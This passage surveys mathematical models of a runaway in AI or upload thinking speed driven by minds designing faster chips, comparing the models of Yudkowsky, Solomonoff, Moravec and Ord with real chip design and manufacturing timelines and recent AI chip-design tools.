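Buyers seem to value speed. Erdil found that prices in 2024 were consistent with customers valuing a token about eight times as much if it was delivered twice as fast. OpenAI reports that its researchers used to run experiments overnight and check the results in the morning, but are now moving towards several rounds in a working day. Speed is also getting cheaper. Fast mode launched at $150 or more per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, and by November 2026 it cost $40 for Claude Opus 5.5. It made both models up to 2.5 times faster than standard.

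## Models in which the faster mind designs its own hardware

When people design the chips, each doubling of a mind's speed takes about as long as the last. If fast minds design them, each new machine can arrive sooner than the one before. Models of this feedback loop go back to the 1980s. In the simplest ones, speed becomes infinite within a few years, and much of the later work is about which added assumptions prevent that.

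### The four-year limit

Yudkowsky's 1996 essay has the shortest version of the argument. Chalmers quotes its premise: "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work." Once artificial researchers match human ones, they take two calendar years to double their speed. The next doubling also takes them two years of work, but they now get through that in one calendar year. The one after takes six months, then three, and the intervals add up to a finite total:

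2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4 years

| Doublings completed | Calendar years elapsed | Speed | Time left before the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 years |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 years |
| 3 | 3.5 | 8 | 6 months |
| 5 | 3.875 | 32 | 6.5 weeks |
| 10 | 3.996 | 1,024 | 34 hours |
| 20 | Just under 4 | About 1 million | 2 minutes |

An upload whose chips came from human engineers, at one doubling every two years, would only have reached s = 4 by then.

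The researchers would notice no acceleration, because every doubling takes them two subjective years of work. All twenty doublings in the table take them 40 subjective years, about the length of a career. An upload that waits for human engineers would instead perceive hardware progress as slowing down.

Chalmers applies the argument to the chip industry. He assumes that processor speed will keep doubling every two years, and that human-level AI then takes over the design of new processors. The design cycle then keeps shortening and soon reaches a limit point. He also combines this with an intelligence explosion, in which each generation is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Speed and intelligence then both pass every finite level within four years. After ten generations the machine is about 1,000 times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent, and the later generations fit into the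 four years only because of the extra speed.

The four-year figure assumes that improvements arrive in lumps. The researchers spend the whole first two years at s = 1, although they must have made some progress after one. Suppose instead that they move to slightly better hardware all the time. If speed doubles every *T* subjective years, it grows at a rate of (ln 2 / T) × s per subjective year. Since *s* subjective years pass in each calendar year, the growth per calendar year is

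ds/dt = (ln 2 / T) × s²

Starting from s = 1, the solution is

s = 1 / (1 − t × ln 2 / T)

The denominator reaches zero at t = T/ln 2, which is about 2.9 years for T = 2. Each doubling takes 28% less time than when speed increases in steps. Larger steps delay the limit, to 5.3 years if the researchers quadruple their speed every four subjective years.

Slower progress only postpones the limit. At 12% a year, the earlier estimate for ordinary sequential programs, speed doubles about every six years. The limit then comes after about 12 years if upgrades come in steps, or about 9 if they are continual.

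When Yudkowsky posted the argument to a mailing list, Hanson (1996) replied with two short objections in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*. One was that computer power is not the same as smartness. The answer, posted that evening under the same heading (1996), was that the two don't have to be the same, because once computers are about as intelligent as people, gains in speed alone are enough. That seems right, at least on this point, since nothing in the series requires cleverer researchers.

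Hanson's other objection, that someone needed to show why computer power should double every two *subjective* years, is harder to answer. Past doublings were measured in calendar years and took a large workforce with factories and money. Counting in subjective years assumes that only the engineers' thinking takes time. It also assumes that all the engineers speed up together, because one fast upload among thousands of human colleagues would barely shorten the cycle.

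### What infinite speed means in a model

Hardly anybody who builds these models expects infinite speed. Chalmers says the laws of physics rule it out, though he thinks the argument still gives some reason to expect speeds close to the physical limit. Solomonoff wrote in 1985 that infinities in science usually show that the equations stop being valid near that point. Li, Gao and colleagues report in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) that recent modellers of AI-driven software research interpret the infinities in their own models the same way. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that he isn't sure anyone working on the subject believes the infinity will happen.

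Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, compares these infinities with the ones in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity. The infinities in those theories mark where they stop applying, and physicists still use them everywhere else. He would judge a growth model by how well it fits history before the infinity. He also notices an opposite bias among economists, who usually choose equations that exclude explosive growth from their published models.

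A finite top speed makes little difference to the dates. If the four-year series stopped at s = 1,000, it would still have run for 3.99 years. Stopping after three doublings would matter far more, because the mind would then be at s = 8 and improving at some ordinary pace. Whether the premise holds for the first few doublings is therefore more important than what happens at very high speeds.

Models of this kind can stop matching the data before the date at which they predict infinity. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of the same shape to two thousand years of world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population did grow extremely fast for a while, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. David Thorstad uses this case in *Against the singularity hypothesis*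 (2024) to argue that evidence of rapid growth now isn't evidence that it will last through several more tenfold increases. Anyone who believes in the explosion therefore has to argue both that growth is rapid and that it will last that long.

### Solomonoff's growing community of researchers

The 2, 1, 1/2 series often carries Solomonoff's name, and Ord attributes it to him. But Solomonoff didn't model the speed of a mind. His two equations describe a community of computer scientists, part human and part machine, that keeps getting larger:

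dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

The symbols are:

- *c*, the size of the community. The human computer scientists at the start count as 1.
- *x*, the amount of computing power a dollar buys, also set to 1 at the start.
- *R*, the money spent on AI computers each year. At R = 1, a year's spending at starting prices buys machines equal to the whole human community.
- *A*, how quickly a community of size 1 makes computing cheaper. Solomonoff assumed that human researchers alone would double *x* every four years, so A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173.

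In the first equation, steady spending buys more artificial researchers each year as computing gets cheaper. In the second, the price of computing falls by a larger percentage each year as the research community grows. If artificial researchers double the size of that community, the doubling time falls from four years to two.

The second equation can also be written dx/dt = A c x. Dividing this by the first equation removes time from the problem:

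dx/dc = A c / R

With c = 1 and x = 1 at the start, this gives

x = 1 + A (c² − 1) / (2R)

Putting that back into the first equation leaves one equation for the size of the community:

dc/dt = R + A (c² − 1) / 2

The c² term makes the community reach infinite size in finite time for any positive *R*. This time is the integral of 1/(dc/dt) from c = 1 to infinity, which has an exact solution. Solomonoff's published figures are all slightly too high.

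| R | Limit according to Solomonoff | Limit by exact integration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

The differences are too small to affect his argument. More strikingly, cutting the spending to a hundredth multiplies the time to reach the limit by less than five. With little money, most of that time in the model passes while the human community makes computing cheap.

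The middle row is Solomonoff's own scenario. In 1985 he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost about $10 million. Matching the world's computer scientists would take ten thousand such machines, which would have cost $100 billion then but only $100 million after forty years of falling prices. Someone who then spent $10 million a year would reach the limit in about 11 years. Solomonoff thought infinity "a bit high", but he expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold. In his equations, nearly all of that growth comes at the end. The community doubles after 5.3 years, and reaches ten times its original size after 9.8 years and a hundred times after 10.9.

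For large *c*, this equation has the same squared form as the equation for a speed explosion, so their curves look alike. But no machine in Solomonoff's community has to think faster than a person.

In an afterthought to the essay, Solomonoff gave a reason to prefer one large machine to many small ones. Human scientists who work together have to compress their ideas into words, whereas the parts of one machine could share everything in detail. Multiplying a machine's capacity by *n* might therefore multiply its scientific output by much more than *n*. This assumes that the parts can exchange this detail quickly, but communication between chips holds back large brain simulations and language models today.

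He was also frank about the model's weakest part, the assumption that computing will keep getting exponentially cheaper. Radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, had made the past declines possible. He could see a few more coming, but for the ones after that, he wrote, people had only a faith based on past performance.

### How strong the feedback has to be

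The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), modelled computer speed more directly. He assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge, *W*, multiplies the speed of computers, *V*:

V = exp(W)

If a fixed number of people add to knowledge at a steady rate, then dW/dt = 1 and V = exp(t), which is ordinary Moore's law. If computers do all the research at a rate proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = V. Combining this with V = exp(W) gives dV/dt = V², which is the speed explosion again, with units chosen so that the constant is 1.

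Moravec considered it most realistic for people to keep working while computers gradually overtake them, so that dW/dt = 1 + V. If computers start out weak, they reach the limit much sooner with this help. Suppose human engineers alone would double computer speed every two years, and computers at first contribute 1% as much to research as people do. The computers would need 288 years to reach the limit if people stopped working, but only 13.3 years if people continued. Human engineers working alone would take almost exactly as long to make computers fast enough to contribute as much as people.

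Moravec soon decided that V = exp(W) was "surely too optimistic". He had pictured independent inventions multiplying each other's benefits, such as a sorting method that halves the work and a circuit technique that doubles the number of gates. But a lot of new knowledge replaces older knowledge or weakens its effect, and searching through more of it takes more computing. So he tried weaker links between knowledge and speed. Several of them, including V = W², still produced the limit, but making speed proportional to knowledge, V = W, gave only exponential growth. His example for V = W² had both the power of each computer and the number of computers growing with knowledge, so that version again depends partly on having more machines.

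In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec looked for the boundary by writing growth as a power of the current level:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), with solution x = (n / (n − t))^n

Any exponent above 1 produces a limit at t = n. The speed explosion has an exponent of 2, so n = 1. If one unit of time is 2.9 years, as it is when speed would otherwise double every two years, then an exponent of 1.1 puts the limit at 29 years and an exponent of 1.01 puts it at 288. Such a process is at first hard to tell from ordinary exponential growth. With an exponent of 1.1, speed is only 5% ahead of the exponential after 2.9 years.

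Moravec also found that speed can grow faster than any exponential without ever becoming infinite. The equation dx/dt = x(1 + log x) gives x = exp(e^t − 1), an exponential of an exponential. On the same scale of years, speed would reach about 600 times its starting value after 5.8 years and almost 200 million times after 8.7. According to Sandberg's survey, the inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this kind of equation because he found infinite information implausible. If the logarithm is squared, speed again becomes infinite in a finite time.

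Sandberg concludes that even slightly increasing returns generally lead to radical growth. It isn't surprising that so many models produce it, so the existence of such a model is poor evidence by itself. The size of the exponent needs evidence, and a small error in it can change the answer completely.

### Harder ideas and diminishing returns

Yudkowsky's series assumes that a doubling always takes the same amount of thought, but in chipmaking, doublings have become harder to achieve. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish go first. He cites a study by Nicholas Bloom and other economists, who found that semiconductor research was only about one-eighteenth as productive in 2014 as in 1971. The industry kept Moore's law going by spending far more on researchers and equipment.

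The effect on a speed explosion can be worked out. Suppose each doubling takes *d* times as much thought as the one before. The researchers are also twice as fast each time, so the calendar time per doubling changes by a factor of d/2. If *d* is below 2, the intervals still shrink, and with a first doubling of two years the limit comes after

2 / (1 − d/2) years

At d = 1.5 that is 8 years, and at d = 1.9 it is 40. At d = 2 every doubling takes two calendar years, so the explosion becomes steady exponential growth. Above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last.

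Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Spreading an eighteenfold rise in the work needed over those doublings gives a *d* of about 1.14, which raises the limit from 4 years to 4.7. By itself, the falling productivity of chip research therefore weakens the argument only slightly.

Serial speed has a worse record than transistor counts. On Hennessy and Patterson's estimates, single-thread speed doubled only about three times between 2003 and 2015, and the time per doubling rose from about 1.7 years to six. If research effort grew by 7% a year, the average rate implied by the Bloom figure, each doubling took about twice as much work as the last, which puts *d* right at the threshold. This estimate is crude because it covers only three doublings, includes the end of Dennard scaling and counts a lot of research that was never meant to raise serial speed. But it makes a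 runaway in serial speed look much less likely than the transistor figures do.

Faster researchers also add only labour. Part of the industry's extra spending went on capital, such as equipment and factories, and a mind at s = 100 doesn't get a hundred times the budget.

Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that the *intelligence* of machines will explode. Speed avoids one problem with that claim, which is that nobody agrees on how to measure intelligence, but his complaint about growth assumptions still applies. To show how much these models assume, he cites one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. He thinks such a claim is so unlikely at the outset that it needs very strong evidence, and that its defenders have offered little beyond suggestive arguments.

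The computer scientist Ed Felten argues from a different kind of diminishing returns in his Princeton CITP post. Computer chess ratings rose in an almost straight line for more than thirty years, while the computing power and algorithms behind them improved exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, a far more intelligent designer will be only slightly better at it. Felten calculates that intelligence would then grow barely faster than a straight line, roughly as *T* log *T*, where *T* is time. He says nobody knows whether machine design is like this, but he finds it very plausible.

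This argument against a speed explosion has two problems. First, the rating scale is logarithmic. Ord points out that a steady gain in Elo points is an exponential gain in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, so the same chess record looks linear in Elo and exponential in odds. Second, a designer who thinks twice as fast finishes the same design in half the time, so the pace of design work rises in proportion to speed, not to its logarithm. Each year of design work could still bring diminishing returns, but even if every subjective year added only a fixed amount of speed, speed would grow exponentially in calendar time.

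Felten also treats an earlier post as having settled that growth won't be faster than exponential. Showing that growth can't become infinite would not establish this, because growth under Moravec's equation with the logarithm eventually exceeds every exponential but is still finite at every date.

### Loops that run in steps

In an equation like ds/dt ∝ s², feedback is instantaneous. A real loop runs in steps, because the designers don't speed up until somebody has built the machine they designed. Ord compares this with a microphone placed too near a speaker. The sound takes time to travel back to the microphone, so the volume climbs in steps. At a distance of 30 metres, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, and a smooth equation describes the climb well enough. But for many loops that could improve AI, one step may take months or years.

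Ord's "Singularity Theorem" gives the exact conditions for a stepwise loop to reach infinity by a finite date. Both of these have to be true:

- The generation times of successive trips round the loop add up to a finite total.
- The gains from successive trips add up to more than any finite number.

If the generation times have no finite total, only a finite number of trips fit in before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount, so the level on that date is finite. If the gains have a finite total, the level stays bounded however many trips there are. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, the process passes any given level after a finite number of trips, all of which finish before the date set by the total generation time.

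Yudkowsky's series meets both conditions, since its generation times add up to four years and speed keeps doubling, but a series can meet them without doubling. Suppose again that every new machine takes two subjective years to design. If successive machines run at s = 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the generation times add up to about 3.3 years and speed becomes infinite. If they run at s = 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the generation times also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their sum has no limit. A thousand generations take about 15 years. Ord credits Moravec with noticing this difference.

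Speed can't reach infinity by a finite date if generation times stay too long, however large the gain per trip. If a loop always takes one year and multiplies speed by 2, then 4, then 16, then 256, the doubling time falls from twelve months to six months, then three months, then six weeks, and continues towards zero. Speed is still finite at every date, because only one trip fits into each year. A shrinking doubling time is therefore necessary for a runaway to infinity but doesn't guarantee one. Ord similarly warns that a measure of AI that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the next would never reach infinity if the pattern continued, even though it would look like the start of a runaway.

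The theorem classifies growth by what happens in the infinitely long run, which can be a bad guide to the next few years. In one of Ord's examples, the *n*th trip takes 1/n of a year, say, and multiplies the level *A* by 2^A. Starting from 1, the level passes a number with more than 600 digits in just over two years, but it never reaches infinity. In another example, the *n*th trip takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 of a year, and adds only 1/n to the level. This process reaches infinity after about a century, but the first would be much more worrying over the coming decade.

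The dates in all these models also look more precise than they should. In the model by Li and colleagues, each improvement arrives after a random wait, and the average wait gets shorter as capability grows. If Yudkowsky's intervals of 2, 1, 1/2 years and so on are averages of such random waits, the limit still comes after four years on average, but with a standard deviation of 2.3 years. As the limit approaches, the remaining time shrinks but stays uncertain by the same percentage.

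### A floor on the generation time

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops that improve AI, such as rewriting the software around a model, take seconds, but he expects these to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. Developing a better way to train a model takes months. The longest loop he mentions is in hardware. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest features on today's chips, would take decades.

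Once the generation time stops falling, speed no longer becomes infinite in a finite time. Growth is then linear if each generation adds a fixed amount of speed, and exponential, though possibly very fast, if each adds a fixed proportion. Suppose speed doubles with every generation and no generation can take less than three months. The mind reaches s = 8 after 3.5 years, as in Yudkowsky's series, and then doubles its speed every three months. It reaches s = 32 at four years, when the original series becomes infinite, and s = 512 a year later.

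Ord finds the fixed-proportion case quite plausible and describes its phases. Progress starts as an exponential at the pace of human research. As AI does more of the work, generation times fall and the growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential for a while. It then settles into a new exponential at machine pace, and finally levels off as the system runs out of room to improve. Models with infinities could fit the second phase well but be wrong about the later phases.

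Each trip might add a larger proportion than the last. A team at s = 32 that waits three months for a factory has eight subjective years to think, and at s = 512 it has 128. If the extra thought improves the next machine by a larger factor, growth stays faster than exponential even with a floor. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a model of software research in which improvements help the researchers only after a fixed delay. Any delay prevents growth from becoming infinite in a finite time, but growth is still doubly exponential when returns are high enough. With a three-month delay and their illustrative returns to research, the logarithm of software quality doubles about every six months.

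Chip designers learn much from testing their chips, so a century of thought between chips may not be a hundred times as useful as a year of it. Ord's exponential and Li and colleagues' double exponential differ mainly in their assumptions about how useful the extra thought is, and both papers treat that question purely mathematically.

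## How long it takes to design and make better chips

Chip companies usually need two to four years to turn the first plans for a high-end processor into working machines in a data center. They release products more often because they start each one before finishing the last. But the generation time includes the whole period, and how far it can shrink depends on how much of the work is thinking.

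### From plans to working machines

*Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), which describes an AI system for designing chips, lists the main steps before manufacture. Engineers first choose the architecture, such as the number of cores and the amount of memory beside them. They then describe the circuits in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies how data moves between storage elements at each tick of the clock. Software converts this code into logic gates, and engineers use more software to place the gates, route the wires between them and keep heat and power within limits.

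Engineers check the design throughout a project, and surveys by the design-software company Siemens suggest that this takes about half of the project's time. They are so thorough because they can't patch most mistakes in finished silicon. Once they are satisfied, they send the design to a factory (a step called "tape-out") and wait months for the first chips. In Siemens's 2024 survey, only 14% of projects got a chip that was ready for production on the first attempt. The rest had to change the design and wait again. In 2024, for example, Nvidia had to change one of the masks that print the layers of its Blackwell chips, because too few of the chips were usable.

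Manufacturing a chip takes more than a thousand steps, nearly all of them in sequence. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, said in 2021 that the process takes about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips. Packaging and final testing add about six weeks. Operators then have to install the chips in servers and connect them to power, cooling and each other.

The table also includes some slower processes that chip designers depend on. Companies rarely publish a full breakdown, so the ranges for design, testing and installation are rough.

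| Stage | Typical time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 3 to 12 months | Thinking and simulation |
| Circuit design, layout and checking | 1 to 2 years | Thinking and computing |
| First silicon | 4 to 9 months, longer if there is a fault | Mostly manufacture and testing |
| Volume manufacture | 3 to 5 months | Physical work |
| Packaging and final tests | About 6 weeks | Physical work |
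| Installation | Weeks to months | Physical work |
| New manufacturing process | 2.5 to 3 years after the last one | Thinking and physical experiments |
| New factory | 2 to 4 years | Mostly construction |
| New kind of lithography machine | 7 to 30 years | Thinking and physical experiments |

Some projects move much faster than usual. Google's engineers reported in 2017 that they had designed, checked, built and deployed their first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an AI chip, in 15 months. It was a fairly simple chip, made with an older manufacturing process.

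Computing falls between thinking and physical work. A fast mind has to wait for its simulations to finish, but better hardware also runs them faster. If the simulations speed up as much as the mind does, the wait feels no longer to the mind than before. If they speed up less, they take up a growing share of the design time.

### Processes, factories and lithography

A designer can improve a chip's layout without changing how the factory makes transistors. Such redesigns gave neuroAIx and the Cerebras wafers their large speedups. But each redesign is hard to repeat, and eventually the designer needs a better manufacturing process.

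TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, began volume production of its 5-nanometer process in 2020, its 3-nanometer process at the end of 2022 and its 2-nanometer process at the end of 2025. The gaps between these dates are shorter than the development times because teams work on successive processes at the same time. Each team has to run test wafers through the factory, measure the results, change something and try again. A faster mind could plan better experiments and learn more from each one, but the wafers would take just as long to process.

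New processes often need new factories. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, chip factories built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of about 680 days from the start of construction to production. TSMC's first factory in Arizona took about three and a half years.

Lithography machines change even more slowly. Research on extreme ultraviolet lithography began in the 1980s, and chipmakers first used it in high-volume production around 2019. ASML, the Dutch company that makes these machines, committed money to a higher-resolution version in 2016 and shipped the first one in late 2023.

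These slower loops involve a lot of thinking, so faster minds would shorten them somewhat. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will speed up research less where experiments are slow or expensive, and developing new manufacturing processes requires such experiments.

### A two-year generation with half a year of physical work

Suppose each new machine takes 1.5 subjective years of thought and half a calendar year of physical work, and doubles the designers' speed. The designers start at human speed and move to each machine as soon as it is ready.

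| Generation | Designers' speed | Thinking (years) | Physical work (years) | Total time elapsed (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.19 | 0.5 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 5.4 |

The designers reach s = 32 after five generations, which take 5.4 years. If faster chips did not speed up the designers, the five generations would take ten years. If the designers spent all of each generation's original two years thinking, as in the models without delay, the five generations would take 3.9 years.

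By the fifth generation, physical work takes 84% of the time. The interval between machines settles near half a year, so speed keeps doubling about twice a year. Ten generations take eight years and bring the designers to s = 1,024.

The result depends on how long the physical work takes. If each two-year generation instead has a year of thought and a year of physical work, five generations take 6.9 years. With half a year of thought and 18 months of physical work, they take 8.5 years. The first case's half-year of physical work is probably optimistic, because manufacture and packaging alone can take 26 weeks, leaving no time to test a first version, fix faults or install the machines.

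Wafers spend much of their time in the factory waiting for a free machine. Factories can rush a few wafers ahead of the rest, and the owner of a very fast mind might pay a lot for that. A fast designer could also check the design so carefully that the first version works.

The assumed doubling matters even more. Unchanged sequential programs have recently sped up by about 12% a year, or 25% per two-year generation. If each new machine speeds up the designers by only 25%, five generations take 7.5 years and the designers reach s = 3.1. Their speed would then grow faster than it would with human engineers, but too slowly to count as an explosion.

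### Chip research keeps needing more effort

The example also assumes that every generation of chips takes the same amount of thought, although chip research has become about eighteen times less productive since the early 1970s. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), the source of that figure, counts researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so the figure also reflects spending on equipment. Research productivity in the industry fell by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which reported on an earlier version of the study.

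A simple growth equation shows what this means for faster researchers. Let *A* be the density of transistors and *S* the research effort:

growth rate of A = constant × S × A^(−β)

The exponent β measures how quickly chip research gets harder as chips get better. If β is 0, the same effort always brings the same percentage improvement. For density to keep doubling every two years, effort has to grow β times as fast as density. Density grew at about 35% a year (compounded continuously) and effort at about 6.8%, so β is about 0.2.

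If the industry stopped adding researchers and the existing ones kept thinking at human speed, chip density would still grow about 77-fold in twenty years. That is much slower than doubling every two years, which would give 1,024-fold growth.

If the researchers run on their own chips and their speed rises in proportion to density, then *S* is proportional to *A* and the growth rate is proportional to A^0.8. Growth still accelerates, and without delays the limit rises only from 2.9 years to about 3.6. In the example with half a year of physical work, the same diminishing returns raise the time for five generations from 5.4 years to 5.8. For chips, the physical delay slows the feedback more than the growing difficulty of research does.

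But doubling the researchers' speed probably won't double the research effort, since they also need test wafers, machines and factories. If a 1% increase in thinking speed raises effective effort by λ%, where λ is between 0 and 1, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − 0.2). Growth then accelerates only if λ is above 0.2, a condition that still looks fairly easy to meet. With λ = 0.5, the limit comes after nearly ten years.

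This condition is harder to meet for serial speed. Unchanged sequential programs have recently sped up only about a third as fast as transistor density has grown. If that ratio holds, λ must be above about 0.6, so thinking must account for most of what makes chip research productive. Nobody seems to have measured λ. If an upload can use most of the extra transistors to think faster, acceleration therefore continues despite the diminishing returns that Bloom and colleagues found, but it could easily fail if the upload can't.

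It also matters why productivity fell. Van Reenen (2017), one of the four economists, suggested that productivity in semiconductors may have fallen so fast because effort rose so sharply. Large teams may duplicate work or have to wait for each other's results. One researcher who thinks ten times faster avoids some of this, because each idea can build on the last. In that case β overstates how much harder the research would get for a faster mind. But if productivity fell because the easy ideas ran out, thinking faster doesn't avoid the problem.

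### Engineers who run on their own chips

Chip engineers use computers, so faster chips already help to design faster chips. In a 2008 blog post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky argued that this loop is weak. He imagined giving Intel's engineers only computers from 1998, or computers from 2018 in sealed boxes so that they couldn't copy the technology. He guessed that a chip generation might take 19 months with the older computers or 17 with the newer ones, instead of 18.

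One reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could easily afford to link many old computers together, though he conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem. Another reader thought the real bottleneck was getting each new manufacturing process to work reliably.

Yudkowsky then supposed that the engineers themselves were uploads running on Intel's chips. If R(t) describes how fast computers become after *t* years of research at human speed, then the uploads' subjective time *y* follows

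dy/dt = R(y)

This rule works for any history of progress, including one with setbacks. If chip research would stall for ten years with human engineers, uploads running at s = 64 would get through the same ten subjective years in about eight weeks. If the uploads got chips from six doublings ahead, their research would immediately go 64 times faster. Intel's human engineers would barely speed up with the same chips, which is the difference Yudkowsky wanted to show.

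The calculation removes the physical delay by assumption. Yudkowsky put the whole economy on the chips, including investors and customers, and gave the uploads robots and sensors that sped up with them. He said the scenario was not "the tiniest bit realistic", and that if robots and sensors were the bottleneck, *R* should describe progress in those instead.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts from their 2008 debate. Hanson called the model "extremely stark" because it left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include. He also thought feedback loops were too common to prove much. For example, larger populations produce more inventors, and cheaper transport allows more specialized industries, which can then improve transport. Yet economic growth has rarely accelerated for long.

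Hanson compared models of explosive growth to a start-up's sales forecast. The start-up could list many possible models of demand, find that half of them predict billions in profit, and conclude that it is a great investment. Investors would be right to doubt this, because very few companies grow like that. He also argued that researchers pick the easiest ideas first, which is a basic cause of diminishing returns. Yudkowsky answered that human economies have diminishing returns partly because of poor incentives, regulation and the difficulty of running large organizations, and that these causes might not apply to a single mind.

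The history of chip research partly supports both arguments. Ideas did get harder to find, as Hanson expected, but not fast enough by themselves to cancel the gain from faster researchers. Neither argument accounts for how long a factory needs, which is a good reason to want the less stark model Hanson called for.

In 2013, Yudkowsky recalled asking the inventor Ray Kurzweil why his chart showed computing power rising at the same rate even after machines became far more capable than people. Kurzweil had replied that the trend would continue because of those machines. Yudkowsky thought this treated Moore's law as if it depended only on the passage of time. He argued that engineers make the progress, so faster engineers should make it faster.

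He extended the argument to minds that run a million times faster than humans. They would probably no longer take 18 months to produce the next generation of chips, but in today's factories they might still need about half a year, which would be half a million subjective years for them. They would presumably spend some of that time looking for faster ways to make things, though they would have to build the new equipment with the old.

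Hanson preferred to forecast from similar events in the past, because people who reason from the details of a plan tend to be too confident. Even so, his forecast was bold. He concluded from earlier jumps in growth, such as farming and industry, that the world economy might double every week to month after another such jump. He and Yudkowsky disagreed more about whether one small group could achieve very fast growth alone than about whether such growth was possible.

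Yudkowsky also suggested a test for whether thinking or equipment limits a field. Thinking is the bottleneck if a laboratory closes at night so that its researchers can sleep, and equipment is the bottleneck if the laboratory schedules every minute of equipment time. Chip designers go home at night, but chip factories run around the clock. By this test, faster minds would speed up chip design a great deal and manufacturing much less.

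He thought slow sensors and robots could hold back an AI's growth the way delayed neutrons slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. A fast mind would invest in better robots because they would be worth a lot to it, but they would still take time to build. He expected an AI to spread onto existing computers or improve its algorithms first, and to wait for new chip factories only if those options ran out.

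### What AI has done in chip design

AI now helps with several stages of design. Google researchers reported in 2021 that their system, later named AlphaChip, could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that takes human engineers months. Google used it on several generations of TPUs. In 2024 the company said AlphaChip's layouts for one of them, Trillium, used 6.2% less wire than those of human experts.

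Other researchers disputed how good AlphaChip was. A group at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and found that older techniques and commercial software often did as well or better. The chip designer Igor Markov criticized the original paper's methods and reporting. AlphaChip's developers replied that the San Diego group had skipped pre-training and used much less computing power. The journal *Nature* investigated and let the paper stand, with an addendum. The dispute is mainly about whether AlphaChip beats other software, and all of these programs work far faster than people do by hand.

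AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly rewrites and tests code, made a smaller contribution to hardware in 2025. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google's engineers checked the change and included it in a forthcoming TPU. It also made a key part of the software that trains Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. This speedup came from better code on existing chips, so it isn't evidence of faster hardware.

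Newer agents built on language models attempt whole designs. The developers of Design Conductor say that their second version designed a chip for running AI models in 80 hours. The first version, about six months earlier, could design a fairly simple processor but was weak at architecture and timing and needed very precise instructions. Manufacturing a chip takes far longer than 80 hours, so the figure covers only design work.

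As of December 2025, no language-model agent had taken an industrial chip to tape-out without human help, according to *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of AI in chip design. The survey lists the lack of tests on real silicon as a major criticism of the field. It predicts that agents will handle blocks of a chip by themselves in three to five years and explore the architecture of whole chips later.

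*Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (2026) finds that agents do well when they write a program describing what the chip should do, let existing software translate it into RTL and then refine the result. It reports that OpenAI used agents with this kind of software for its Jalapeño chip, announced in August 2026. But OpenAI has not published its design process, so outsiders can't tell how much time the agents saved.

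Suppose that agents eventually do all the thinking for a new chip in 80 hours. In the example with 1.5 years of thought and half a year of physical work, the generation time would fall from two years to just over six months. Chip progress would be almost four times faster, but this would be a one-time gain, because running the agents on faster chips could save at most another 80 hours per generation. Beyond that, extra speed would help only if it led to better designs or faster manufacturing.

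### Better chips and more chips

Many researchers who study feedback in AI now leave hardware aside because it is slow to improve. Chan, Winter and colleagues note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that developers can use improved software almost immediately, while better hardware typically depends on "years-long manufacturing and construction cycles". The paper, whose contributors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic and several prominent academics, therefore concentrates on software.

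Eth and Davidson (2025) make the same choice in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They note that skeptics often doubt whether AI systems could build better chips quickly enough, and reply that software might improve dramatically even if it runs on existing chips. This answers an objection to the intelligence explosion, but the objection still applies to an explosion in hardware speed, which requires manufacturing new chips.

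Chan and colleagues also cite estimates that each doubling of research effort brings 1.2 to 1.9 doublings of progress in three areas of AI software. They put the figure for transistor density at about 5, because density grew five times as fast as research effort. By this measure, chip research has better returns than AI research. The case for setting hardware aside therefore depends on the delay in producing new chips, and would weaken if somebody found a much quicker way to make them.

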